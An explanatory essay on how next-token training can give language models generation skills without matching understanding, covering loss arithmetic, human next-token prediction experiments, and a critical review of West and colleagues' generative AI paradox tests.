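# The generative AI paradox: how next-token training produces skills unlike human ones

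## Next-token training and human learning

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text and writes a continuation of it. People use these models to write software, translate, summarise documents and solve mathematical problems, but the quality of the results varies in ways that would be surprising in a person's work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, discussed an example in November 2025 in the podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* with Dwarkesh Patel. A model can excel on a test of advanced programming and yet fail to fix a simple bug without adding a second one, which is true of few human programmers. Sutskever said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, a commentary on the interview, also focuses on the contrast between the models' test results and their mistakes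 on simple bugs.

One explanation is that models first learn through a long stage of predicting existing text, whereas people acquire language, knowledge and skill rather differently. A model might therefore have one ability but lack another that nearly always accompanies it in people. West and colleagues gave this idea its best-known form in 2023 as the generative AI paradox hypothesis, which holds that a model may learn to produce expert work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what the training rewards, which can be worked out by reasoning, without an experiment.

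### The training task

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In next-token prediction, the model receives the beginning of an existing text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next would have had a slightly higher probability. A model trained only this way is called a base model.

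Predicting one token at a time may look like a poor way to learn about whole texts. Mathematically, nothing gets lost in the division. The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of a whole text into a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Tewari (2025) points out in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that the identity is exact. It involves no assumption about language. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) infer in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that for any distribution of texts, some next-token predictor reproduces it, including texts whose writers planned the ending before writing the opening. So the complaint that a model "only predicts the next word" does not identify a limit on what the model could express, though the identity does not determine what the model will in fact learn.

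The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, ln 2 (about 0.69) if the probability was one half, and large if the probability was very small. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For example, a model might give the five tokens of "The kettle is hot." the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

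| Token | Probability, given the text before it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| kettle | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| is | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| hot | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| . | 0.4 | 0.916 |

The losses add up to 15.425 nats, or 3.085 nats per token. The five probabilities multiply to one in five million, which is the probability of the whole sentence, and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is also 15.425. Researchers often report perplexity instead of loss. When the loss is in nats, perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. Here it is about 22, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 22 equally likely tokens.

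No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the preceding text does not fully determine what comes next. Even a predictor with the true probabilities would have some average loss per token. For a long text, this average is the entropy rate of the source, and no model's expected loss can be lower. A loss of 2 nats per token therefore includes both this unavoidable loss and loss due to the model's lack of skill, and we cannot tell from the total how much comes from each.

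During training, the model is always given the true preceding tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the model writes, the program picks a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats. In this process, called autoregressive generation, the model continues its own output instead of true text, including any mistakes, so errors can accumulate.

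The assistants people use have also had post-training, meaning all training after the base model. It includes instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and is adjusted according to how each one scores. Reasoning models have learned through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a public conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, Sutskever said that in the first stage the network learns about the world from text, and in the second its developers communicate to it how they want it to behave (transcript published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Embers of Autoregression* that next-word prediction shapes a model's basic nature more than instruction tuning does, because it lasts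 much longer. This conjecture was reasonable in 2023, but it predates reasoning models.

### What comprehension is worth in nats

The definitions lead to an argument for expecting fluent production and understanding to separate. It runs as follows.

1. Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, and every token has the same weight in that average.
2. A skill helps only at the tokens that it makes easier to predict. Its value to the training is the share of such tokens multiplied by the loss it saves at each.
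3. Grammar, style and common phrasing bear on nearly every token. Following a plot, or noticing that a step in a proof is invalid, may bear on very few.
4. No real training run reaches the lowest possible loss.
5. A model can therefore come to write convincing text of some kind and still lack part of the understanding that a human author of that text would have.

Next-token training can reward a model more for predicting punctuation than for understanding a plot. For example, a 1,000-token story might be about two sisters, one of whom has taken some money. A reader who follows the plot can tell which sister it was, but the answer affects only one token, her name in the last sentence. A model that has followed the plot gives the right name a probability close to 1. A model that knows only that it must be one of the two sisters gives each name a probability of 0.5, which adds ln 2, or 0.69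 nats, to its loss. At an average of 2 nats per token, the loss over the whole story is 2,000 nats, so failing to understand the plot adds about 0.035%. If 50 of the tokens are commas and full stops, and the model learns to predict each with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, its loss falls by 50 × ln 1.2, or 9.1 nats. That is about thirteen times the reduction from knowing who took the money. A schoolteacher marking a summary of the story would give more weight to knowing who took the money than to better punctuation.

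The example makes the case look stronger than it is. The relevant comparison is arguably with the loss that a model could still avoid. If 1.9 of the 2 nats are surprise that no reader could avoid, skill could recover only 100 nats over the whole story, and the sister's name accounts for 0.7% of those. Mastered tokens also stop competing for the model's capacity. In the usual set-up, training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the token already has, so a comma predicted at 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the push of a name guessed at 0.5. Comprehension is also rarely useful for only one token. A reader who knows which sister is guilty will predict a little better who changes the subject when the money comes up, and keeping track of who did what helps in millions of other texts.

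Whether the conclusion follows from the premise therefore depends partly on scale. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written after OpenAI announced its model GPT-3 in 2020, argues that networks learn memorised fragments and superficial regularities first. If the model, the data or the computation is too small, training ends with a low loss but with important pieces of the solution missing. With more of all three, these shortcuts predict less well than general methods. The essay estimates that a network can store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But it cannot store all the arithmetic on the internet, so at some point the most compact way to predict the sums is to calculate them. On this view, a skill's small weight delays its appearance but need not prevent it.

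*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) adds a reason to think that the delay never quite ends. It attributes the smooth fall of loss with scale to the data. Natural datasets contain ever rarer features whose frequencies follow a power law, and larger models learn rarer ones. The paper presents this as an intuitive theory, and if it is roughly right, any given model has learned features down to some level of rarity and few that are rarer. The effect of these gaps on loss does not show how much they matter in practice. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* argues that very small reductions in loss can be disproportionately valuable, because the last few tokens that a model gets wrong may be the ones that decide a hard problem.

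### What perfect prediction would require

Sutskever drew a nearly opposite lesson from the same training task. In the conversation with Huang, he described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal, and the text stops just before the name. To predict that word well, a reader has to have put the clues together. Sutskever argued that a network that keeps improving at predicting such words must be understanding the text better. In an interview with Patel the same year, he said more generally that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. Since people's thoughts, feelings and ideas produce what they write, he argued, a network could work those out too.

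The core of the argument is that a predictor has a higher loss than necessary if it ignores something the text depends on, such as a motive, a physical law, or the validity of a proof. A predictor with the lowest possible loss must therefore have the equivalent of a model of everything that shapes text, to the extent that the text reveals it.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) went further and argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a list on the internet gives, on each line, the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply the primes, which is easy. The predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, which no known method can practically do for large primes. The same asymmetry appears in ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment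 showed, but a predictor would have to foresee it. An author may spend days polishing a page that the model must predict in a single pass per token. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting those mistakes requires knowing the people very well. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses this asymmetry to argue against the belief that the abilities of the cleverest human authors limit what a model can learn from their text.

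Yudkowsky's readers mostly accepted that the task does not top out at human ability, but they disputed what follows from this. One observed that the same is true of practically any task, including chess and computing the digits of pi. Another objected that the minimum of a loss function reveals little about the loss a particular system will reach, given its limits and architecture. A defender of the post replied that Yudkowsky was concerned with the direction of the incentive, which still favours better inference after the model has reached human level. That seems the right reading, and on that reading the claim is about the pressure training puts on a model rather than the ability any actual model has reached.

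The two arguments are compatible on this reading. Sutskever's argument concerns a predictor at or near the minimum loss, while the loss-weighting argument concerns one that is still short of it, and the gap can be tiny. Suppose the novel in his example has ten suspects and runs to 100,000 tokens, with an average loss of 2 nats per token. A model that has no idea who did it, and gives each suspect equal probability, loses ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, on the word that names the culprit. That is about a thousandth of one percent of the total loss of 200,000 nats. Solving the case would lower the loss, but an engineer watching the average could not tell that the model had failed to solve it.

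Even the lowest possible loss determines only the probabilities that a model assigns in contexts that occur in the source of its training text. It does not determine how the model responds to requests that never occur there, or how it computes its probabilities. Because predicting all human text is a different task from being a human, Yudkowsky would find it surprising if the models ended up thinking as humans do. Defenders of the loss-weighting argument also expect a difference, but he expects it to make models better than humans at some things as well as worse at others.

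### What people learn from

The easiest difference to quantify is how much language models and people take in. Sutskever told Huang that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, then raised the figure to two billion when Huang asked whether the words in his own head counted. He reasoned that a billion seconds is about thirty years, that people take in at most a few words a second, and that they sleep for much of the time. Huang recalled a paper that estimated the stock of useful training text at 4 to 20 trillion tokens, though he would not vouch for it. By these rough figures, a model trained on the whole stock would see 2,000 to 20,000 times as much language as a person does in a long lifetime (slightly less in words, since a token is often only part of a word). The ratio is even larger for children, who speak fluently and follow stories long before they have heard that many words.

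People learn from more than words. Sutskever treated text and sight as partly interchangeable, with a large amount of text making up for a lack of sight. Models trained on text alone can report that red is closer to orange than to blue, because writing gradually conveys facts about colour and trillions of words are enough to learn them. Someone who has only a billion words needs sight as well. A common reply to the comparison between people and models is that human input is enormous once one counts sight, hearing and touch. This somewhat weakens the claim that people learn from little data, but it doesn't make their data any more similar to a model's.

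Predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, holds that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when the prediction fails. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls this a very close, if inexact, analogue of next-token training. If the theory is right, learning by prediction cannot by itself explain why a system's abilities are unlike a person's, and the explanation has to come from what the system predicts and how much each error counts.

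A child's own actions produce much of the evidence she learns from, as when she pushes a cup off a table and sees what happens to it. Under teacher forcing, a base model is trained only on how other people's text continues, so it never learns from the consequences of its own output. A child's mistakes also vary enormously in how much they matter. Misunderstanding "hot" can lead to a burnt hand, while mishearing "the" as "a" usually doesn't matter, but the cross-entropy loss gives both words equal weight in its average. People also read with goals. Most readers of a detective novel want to find out who did it and would hardly notice if the author had used fewer commas. When people get confused in conversation, they can ask questions, and a teacher who sees a misunderstanding can correct it directly.

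McCoy and colleagues use a comparison from biology to illustrate the effects of such pressures. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food. They propose explaining language models in the same way, by the problem the models had to solve. They divide that problem into the training task, the distribution of training examples, and the architecture of the network. This division is useful because a model's failure at something easy for people may come from next-token prediction, but it may equally come from what people happen to write down or from the form in which text enters the network.

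### People at the models' task

If the two kinds of learning differ this much, people should be bad at the task the models train on. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested this directly with two online games.

In the first experiment, 60 participants read passages of web text and guessed the most likely next token, seeing the true token after each guess. The participants were staff and advisors of the laboratory that ran the study or members of an online group, and were paid 30 dollars an hour. Over 18,530 guesses, their mean accuracy was 29%. GPT-3 reached 56% on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every human player. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%.

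Accuracy on the top guess doesn't measure the rest of the predicted distribution, so a second game was used to estimate human perplexity. People can't write down 50,000 probabilities for every token, so they instead saw a passage of up to 120 tokens with two candidates for the next one, the true token and one generated by GPT-2-small (117 million parameters), and judged how likely one was relative to the other. Each answer gave a ratio of two probabilities. A person's probabilities for all tokens must add up to 1, so dividing each by the probability of the true token gives ratios that add up to 1 divided by that probability. A sample of well-chosen ratios is enough to estimate this sum. The 54 participants supplied 1,640 comparisons and did worse than GPT-2-small on this measure too.

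The accuracy result is more reliable than the perplexity estimate, which assumes that all participants share one set of probabilities and rests on only 120 passages. The interface offered eleven levels of confidence between 1% and 99%, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and someone who knew the language well but judged probabilities poorly would score badly. With few samples, however, the method tends to underestimate the loss, which would make people look better. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude only that human perplexity is high. They also reject an earlier, often repeated estimate of about 12, which would have put people well ahead of GPT-3, because it was extrapolated far beyond the weak models used to fit the curve.

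People's unfamiliarity with tokens explains some of the gap in the first game. Keeping only tokens that are whole words, 62% of the total, shrank the models' lead considerably, though this filter also removes many rare names, where a model's wide knowledge helps it most. The models also had an immense amount of training at exactly this task, while the people had a few hours at best. That difference is largely the point at issue, because people become competent speakers and writers without getting good at predicting the next token.

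GPT-2 wrote less coherent text than people do but was better at predicting the next token. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the tasks. Writing coherently requires finding only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires assigning the right probabilities to all the plausible ones. A model trained to predict therefore has to devote capacity to any feature of the text that helps, including features no reader would consider when judging whether the text made sense.

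## The generative AI paradox hypothesis and its first test

GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text but worse at writing it. By 2023 the newest models also wrote well, and a different mismatch had become more striking. GPT-4 could write a competent short story and then get a simple question about it wrong. The preprint *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) treated such cases as signs of a general pattern, and West, Lu and colleagues (2024) published a revised version under the same title at the International Conference on Learning Representations. They hypothesize that a model's skill at generating expert work need not depend on understanding it. They contrast this with people, who they argue nearly always need a basic understanding before they can produce such work.

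### What the formula claims

For a task t, West and colleagues write the hypothesis like this:

g(human, t) = g(m_g, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(m_u, t) > ε

Here g is a score for generating answers and u is a score for understanding them. m_g is the model that generates, and m_u is the model tested on understanding. In the language experiments they are the same model. The margin ε has to be "reasonably large" but has no fixed value. So if a person and a model generate equally well, the person should score higher on understanding by more than ε.

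The hypothesis compares models with people. Suppose a person and a model each write an acceptable summary 70% of the time, but the person can pick the right summary from a list 95% of the time and the model only 80%. The model scores higher at picking than at writing, but it picks 15 points worse than a person who writes equally well, so the hypothesis holds for any ε below 15 points. Comparing the model's two scores with each other wouldn't mean much, because one is the share of answers that raters accept and the other depends on how many wrong options the list contains and how plausible they are.

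The hypothesis compares models with humans. This is easy to forget, partly because the informal version, that models "acquire generation abilities more effectively than understanding", doesn't mention humans. Some later work compares models only with themselves. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (2024), for example, reports that models did worse at evaluating answers than at producing them. Without a human baseline, this result neither confirms nor refutes the formal hypothesis.

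West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, the model must choose the right answer from a set of candidates. In interrogative evaluation, it must answer questions about a text or image that a model has generated.

### Whether understanding comes first in people

The best-documented human evidence comes from small children. Infants begin to understand words at around 6 months, according to Bergelson's *The Comprehension Boost in Early Word Learning*, and say their first words between 12 and 24 months, according to Clark's *First Language Vocabulary Acquisition*. *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories of Word Comprehension* studied 77 infants, who understood about 51% of the words on a checklist at 15 months and said about 6%. At 18 months they understood 61% and said 17%. *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking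 infants* found that Mandarin-learning infants of 13 to 16 months understood 42 words and said 9 on average. In *Sound Symbolism Facilitates Word Learning in 14-Month-Olds*, Japanese 14-month-olds understood 72 words and said 9 on average, but a few advanced children raised those averages, and the medians were 51 and 3.

These vocabulary counts rely on parents' reports, and parents can tell what a child says more easily than what she understands. *Production Is Only Half the Story*, a study of first words in two East African languages, acknowledges that some researchers distrust such reports of comprehension but cites other data in their favour. The differences are also too large to be explained by modest errors. Clark adds that the asymmetry is lifelong, since adults understand more varieties of their language than they can speak. For example, many English speakers can understand a Glaswegian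 accent but cannot imitate it.

This evidence only partly supports the premise. It shows that people understand many things they cannot produce, but the hypothesis depends on something closer to the converse, that people understand whatever they can produce at a high level. A toddler who understands 72 words and says 9 could still be repeating one of those 9 without knowing what it means, and a count of words would not reveal this.

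Research on learning to program is more directly relevant, because a program can work whether or not its author understands it. Much of this research fits the premise. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) cites evidence that students can usually trace and explain code before they can write similar code, and *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022) reports a strong correlation between writing code and explaining it in plain English.

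There are also many exceptions. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked students on an online introductory course in Finland about small programs they had just submitted. About a third failed at least one question on the first exercise. Some of these students had programs that did not work, but even among the 71 whose program passed every test, 19 could not explain where the values it processed came from. In a later exercise on loops, students had to print a countdown for each of three rockets, and 15 of the 65 with a working program wrongly described what their inner loop did. A common mistake was to say that it printed "Lift off!", which comes after the countdown.

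Some of those answers may have been careless, since the course software accepted any reply and the questions carried almost no marks. But Lehtinen and colleagues found that correct answers predicted later success on the course better than a working program alone did, so the questions seem to have measured something real. The problem also persists beyond the first few weeks. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) cites a study in which a similar proportion of students still got simple questions about their own code wrong at the start of a second course.

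A beginner can reach a working program by guessing, copying and adjusting until the tests pass. This is a human case of production without understanding, and it arises when someone rewards the product without checking how it was made. The programs were tiny, however, and novices wrote them. West and colleagues make their claim about expert-level work, where trial and error is less likely to succeed. The premise probably holds as a strong tendency among experts, but it is less reliable as a rule about everyone who produces something correct.

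### Choosing the right answer

West and colleagues ran the selective test in language on 13 datasets, covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense, and whether one sentence follows from another. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between July and September 2023, on 500 examples per task. In the generative version, a model wrote its own answer and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged whether it was acceptable. In the selective version, the model and the workers each picked the correct answer from a list.

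On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at generating but did worse than them at selecting. Both models did so on 7. In this tally, a narrow gap counts the same as a wide one. The workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to the human ones, usually because GPT-4's were longer, more informative or more elegantly written. When they preferred the human answer, it was because it was brief.

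In one published example, Austin has had a rough day at work, goes to a bar and has a drink. Asked why he did this, GPT-4 wrote that he probably wanted to relax and escape the stress of the day. But when it had to choose among "Settle down", "Go to the bar" and "Order a drink", it chose "Go to the bar", which repeats what Austin did without explaining why.

The same example shows a weakness in the human side of the comparison. The human "generation" was the dataset's existing reference answer, not one written to compete with GPT-4's, and here it was just "Settle down". Eleven of the 13 datasets were originally multiple-choice tests, whose writers needed a correct option and had no reason to write a full or graceful reply. It isn't surprising that raters preferred GPT-4's sentence.

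Summarisation has a similar problem. XSUM, the dataset that West and colleagues used, consists of BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), raters judged news summaries written for the study by freelance writers to be of much higher quality than the reference summaries in XSUM and in another standard dataset.

This matters because the formula starts from the assumption that people and the model generate equally well. If people who were trying could write better answers than GPT-4, they may have been better than a 2023 model at both tasks, and no paradox would be needed to explain the results. West and colleagues could reply that most of the answers were short and easy, and that a conscientious worker would not have written much better ones than GPT-4. That is plausible for a question like the one about Austin,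 but they did not measure it.

The selection scores also favour people somewhat. Each human answer was the majority vote of three workers from a pool of 130 who had done best in a qualifying round. If three people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. GPT-4 apparently answered each question once, at a setting that samples replies at random in proportion to the model's probabilities.

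### Options built to mislead

The most striking language result came from changing the wrong options. West and colleagues made an easy and a hard version of the test for XSUM and FaithDial, a dataset of conversations based on documents. In the easy version, the wrong options were correct answers to other items, so they were usually on a different subject. For the hard version, the researchers replaced up to two names or similar details in the source text with others from the same document, then had GPT-4 write an answer from the altered text. These answers read well and stayed on topic but contained a subtle error.

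On XSUM, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time with easy options and 19% with hard ones, while people scored high on both. Each question had one right option and three wrong ones, so if GPT-4 had simply failed to understand the article and guessed at random, it would have scored about 25%. Its lower score suggests that something about the wrong options made it more likely to choose them.

One possibility is that GPT-4 had written them. If it liked its own style, as the workers did, the human sentence would have been at a disadvantage. The "right" answers have a better documented problem. The XSUM summaries are the opening sentences journalists wrote for their articles, and they often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check 500 of these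 summaries. In 76.9%, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. Usually the journalist had added something, such as the year of an election, and only 7.4% of the summaries misrepresented what the article contained.

A model looking for the one summary that an article fully supports would therefore often find none. People still chose the reference, perhaps because they distinguished an extra fact, which the article doesn't mention, from a wrong name, which contradicts it. GPT-4's failure to make that distinction is a weakness in comprehension. But the fall from 100% to 19% also reflects the peculiarities of XSUM and options designed to mislead, so it is a poor measure of how well GPT-4 understood news articles in general. West and colleagues found very different results on XSUM and FaithDial, and found that models made most of their mistakes when the texts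 were long.

The hard options also affect another finding. Across the 13 tasks, people's selection scores rose more steeply with their generation scores than GPT-4's did, which West and colleagues interpret as a tighter link between the two abilities. They used the hard versions of XSUM and FaithDial in this comparison, so GPT-4's 19% is one of only 13 points that determine the slope for GPT-4.

### Pictures from one system, judgements from another

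The image experiments used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, which made four pictures for each of 100 captions per dataset. Workers judged whether the pictures matched the captions, and the best of the four counted. CLIP and OpenCLIP, two families of models that score how well a picture fits a text, then had to choose the matching picture from two candidates. In the hard version, the wrong picture was also one that Midjourney had made for the caption, but it contained a small mistake. The percentages below are for the largest OpenCLIP model, and guessing would score 50% in every selection column.

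| Source of captions | Midjourney, generating | People, selecting | OpenCLIP, selecting | People, hard version | OpenCLIP, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 85.0 | 92.9 | 81.7 | 85.7 | 63.5 |
| PaintSkill (objects, counts, positions) | 80.4 | 99.3 | 85.3 | 98.6 | 70.8 |
| T2ICompBench (unusual combinations) | 71.2 | 97.0 | 84.5 | 94.0 | 69.0 |
| DrawBench (difficult captions) | 62.6 | 100.0 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 69.1 |

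On three of the four datasets, OpenCLIP scored higher at selecting pictures than Midjourney did at generating them. West and colleagues still count the results as support for the hypothesis, which is consistent with the formula because people selected even better than OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP scored about 100% when the wrong pictures were easy to rule out and about 69% when they were hard to rule out.

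People scored nearly perfectly partly because of how West and colleagues chose the items. They kept a wrong picture only if the workers agreed about it, which removed the pictures that people found ambiguous. No similar filter favoured OpenCLIP. The hard sets were also small, with 42 to 100 items each.

West and colleagues did not ask anyone to draw. They assumed that an average person could not match Midjourney's "stylistic quality", which is surely true, but they measured generation by whether the picture matched the caption. One caption described three fire hydrants, and another a green bus and a yellow tree. A ten-year-old with crayons could draw either, and might well match the caption more reliably than Midjourney did. So it isn't clear that the model outperformed people on the measure the experiment used.

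Midjourney made the pictures and OpenCLIP judged them, so the result does not show one system producing something that it fails to understand. The formula in the 2023 preprint was for a single model, and the published version separates m_g from m_u to allow for cases like this. West and colleagues justify the pairing on the grounds that image generators understand pictures less well than systems built to understand them, so it gave artificial intelligence its best chance. That is a fair defence of a claim about the state of the technology in 2023, but it does little to support the idea that understanding lags when a model learns to generate, because OpenAI trained CLIP only to match pictures with captions.

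### Questions about a model's own work

Interrogative evaluation avoids some of these difficulties. On three of the language datasets, West and colleagues reversed the task. For XSUM, a model received the reference summary, wrote an article to fit it, and then picked what it judged to be the best summary of its own article from a list. For a dialogue dataset, it wrote the conversation leading up to a given line and then chose the line that should follow. The second stage used only texts that workers had judged correct.

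GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered incorrectly, and people who read the same texts were more accurate. This is better evidence than the selective result on XSUM because here the model wrote the article to fit the summary, so the summary should contain little that the article lacks. The texts were also new, so the models could not have seen them in training.

The human baseline was again incomplete. The hypothesis concerns people's understanding of their own work, and West and colleagues assumed this would be nearly perfect instead of testing it by having people write articles and answer questions about them. The Finnish students show that this assumption can be wrong for beginners' code. It is much more reasonable for ordinary prose, since someone who has just written a story can usually say what happens in it. The experiment did establish, without relying on the assumption, that people understood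 GPT-4's texts better than GPT-4 did.

In the preprint, the researchers also questioned GPT-4 by hand about a few stories, looking for simple questions that it got wrong. These examples illustrate the phenomenon but cannot show how common it was, and some of the supposed errors are debatable. In one story, three friends decide to build a house "after years of saving money and sketching designs", and then Bob, the architect, sketches a two-storey house. Asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered that the story mentions it once. The researchers marked this as wrong because Bob must have sketched many designs over the years, but a careful reader could defend GPT-4's answer.

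A more convincing case involves a story in which three friends find treasure and report it to the town authorities. GPT-4 wrote that a reader would expect this decision, but when asked for the most surprising part of the story, it named the same decision.

For images, the questions were about pictures that Midjourney had made from 100 captions, and workers checked that each question was answerable. People answered 96% to 98% correctly, depending on the source of the captions. The best version of BLIP-2, a fairly simple model for answering questions about pictures, scored 85% to 91%. Google's chatbot Bard scored 56% to 74% and Microsoft's BingChat 80% to 87% on the questions they did not refuse. When asked whether a picture of a baseball player waiting for a pitch showed a batter, one model answered no, with the explanation that batter is a mixture of flour and liquid.

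West and colleagues also found the opposite pattern when they gave GPT-4 writing tasks with exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". GPT-4 was often better at telling whether its text met the constraint than at meeting it. They suggest that precise constraints are easy to check but hard to write under, and they call the checking trivial for people. This limits any general claim that models produce better than they judge, but it does not contradict the formula, because testing the formula would require people's scores on the same tasks.

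### Four proposed explanations

West and colleagues offer four hypotheses, for others to test, about why models might generate well without much understanding. The first is the training objective, and the loss-weighting argument is a more exact version of it. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but cannot isolate the objective's effect, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also gone through post-training. The gap between generation and understanding was often larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4, and they expected it to be larger still in weaker models. If so, better models already had a smaller gap in 2023, although the training objective was broadly the same.

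A second explanation is that a language model learns to imitate a medium. People talk to it as if it were an individual, but its training text comes from a vast number of authors, and its output tends to be "distributionally correct rather than individually correct". It gets the style and general shape of a document right more reliably than the details that a comprehension question may depend on. The treasure story fits this explanation quite well. A reader could sensibly give either of GPT-4's answers, but the same reader would be unlikely to give both. West and colleagues accept that a suitable prompt can bring a model closer to imitating one particular person, so if this explanation is right, the gap should depend partly on the prompt.

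West and colleagues also point to the amount and variety of training text as an explanation. An average reader would need more than 32 years to read all of Wikipedia, which is only part of what a large model trains on. A model may therefore have seen the solution to a problem that a person would have to work out, and can produce it without the reasoning. If this is right, a model should do best where its training text contains many similar solutions, and worse on questions about the details of a new text, because no stored answer will fit. Separately, a model may have memorised test questions, but the researchers argue that this would help it equally at generating and selecting answers. It might even help more with selecting, since the model would only have to recognise the correct option, and the true gap would then be larger than the one measured.

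The last explanation is that developers may have favoured architectures and training methods that improve generation because it is more profitable. Most people find it hard to produce an essay or a picture, so a machine that can do it is worth a lot of money, but few customers would pay for one that can only tell which of two pictures shows three fire hydrants. West and colleagues compare this preference for generation to how popular architectures have come to suit languages like English, which has received the most research. If it explains part of the gap, developers could narrow the gap by working as hard on comprehension as they have on generation.

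## Producing answers and judging them

The results of West and colleagues are surprising mainly because judging an answer usually looks easier than producing one. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but the solution takes a minute to check. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason for this. A system that produces only valid answers has to avoid every invalid one it might have given, so it has in effect already judged whether each of them is valid.

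This reason is weaker than it sounds, because a producer can choose what to produce. A student who has memorised one proof of Pythagoras' theorem can write it out perfectly and still miss the error in a proof she has never seen. Kalai and colleagues themselves mention two models that never make an error but couldn't judge a new sentence: one answers "I don't know" to everything, and the other only repeats its error-free training text. Judging can also take more work than producing when an error could be anywhere. Someone summarising a long article can stick to two or three facts that are clearly in it, but someone checking a summary may have to search the whole article for a detail that isn't there.

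### Three measures of a model's judgement

How well a model judges also depends on how a researcher measures it. There are at least three ways to measure it, and the table applies each to a pair of sentences from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023).

| Measure | Applied to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" |
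|---|---|
| Probability | Compute the probability that the model assigns to each sentence and see which is higher |
| Choice | Show the model both sentences and ask which is better English |
| Verdict | Show the model one sentence and ask whether it is good English, yes or no |

The probability can be read directly from the model's output without asking a question. To make a choice or give a verdict, the model must also interpret a question about a piece of text and answer it. A model could have learned that "has" follows "every child" and still be bad at answering questions about grammar.

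Hu and Levy tested whether the measures agree in six models, from one with 80 million parameters to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models predicted the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 recent news items, compared 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and judged sentences from two standard collections of grammar tests. For each item, Hu and Levy computed the probabilities directly and then asked the model for the same judgement in three wordings.

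The models did not report their own predictions perfectly. If they had, they would have given "are" the same probability after "The keys to the cabinet" as after a question about which word is most likely to come next in that sentence. Probabilities read directly from the models were generally at least as accurate as their answers to questions, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Comparing two sentences also revealed more of what the models had learned than judging one sentence alone.

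A wrong verdict is therefore weak evidence of missing knowledge. Hu and Levy discuss an earlier study that asked GPT-3 whether unusual sentences were grammatical and concluded from its answers that it did not understand even common words. They argue that the answers don't show this, because GPT-3 may have known the grammar but failed to answer the question about it. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes a similar comparison and treats the question as an extra demand, which hides more of what a small model can do than of what a large one can do. This might partly explain why West and colleagues often found a larger gap for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.

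Probability has weaknesses as a measure of judgement. A true sentence with a rare word can be less probable than a false one without it, so comparing probabilities works best when two texts differ by only a word or so. Companies also often withhold token probabilities. Hu and Levy left out GPT-4 because OpenAI did not reveal them, so they could not check whether its probabilities were better than its verdicts. A person who asks a chatbot whether a contract is valid receives only the verdict, so a bad verdict matters to her even if the model's probabilities were good.

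### Asking a model about its own answers

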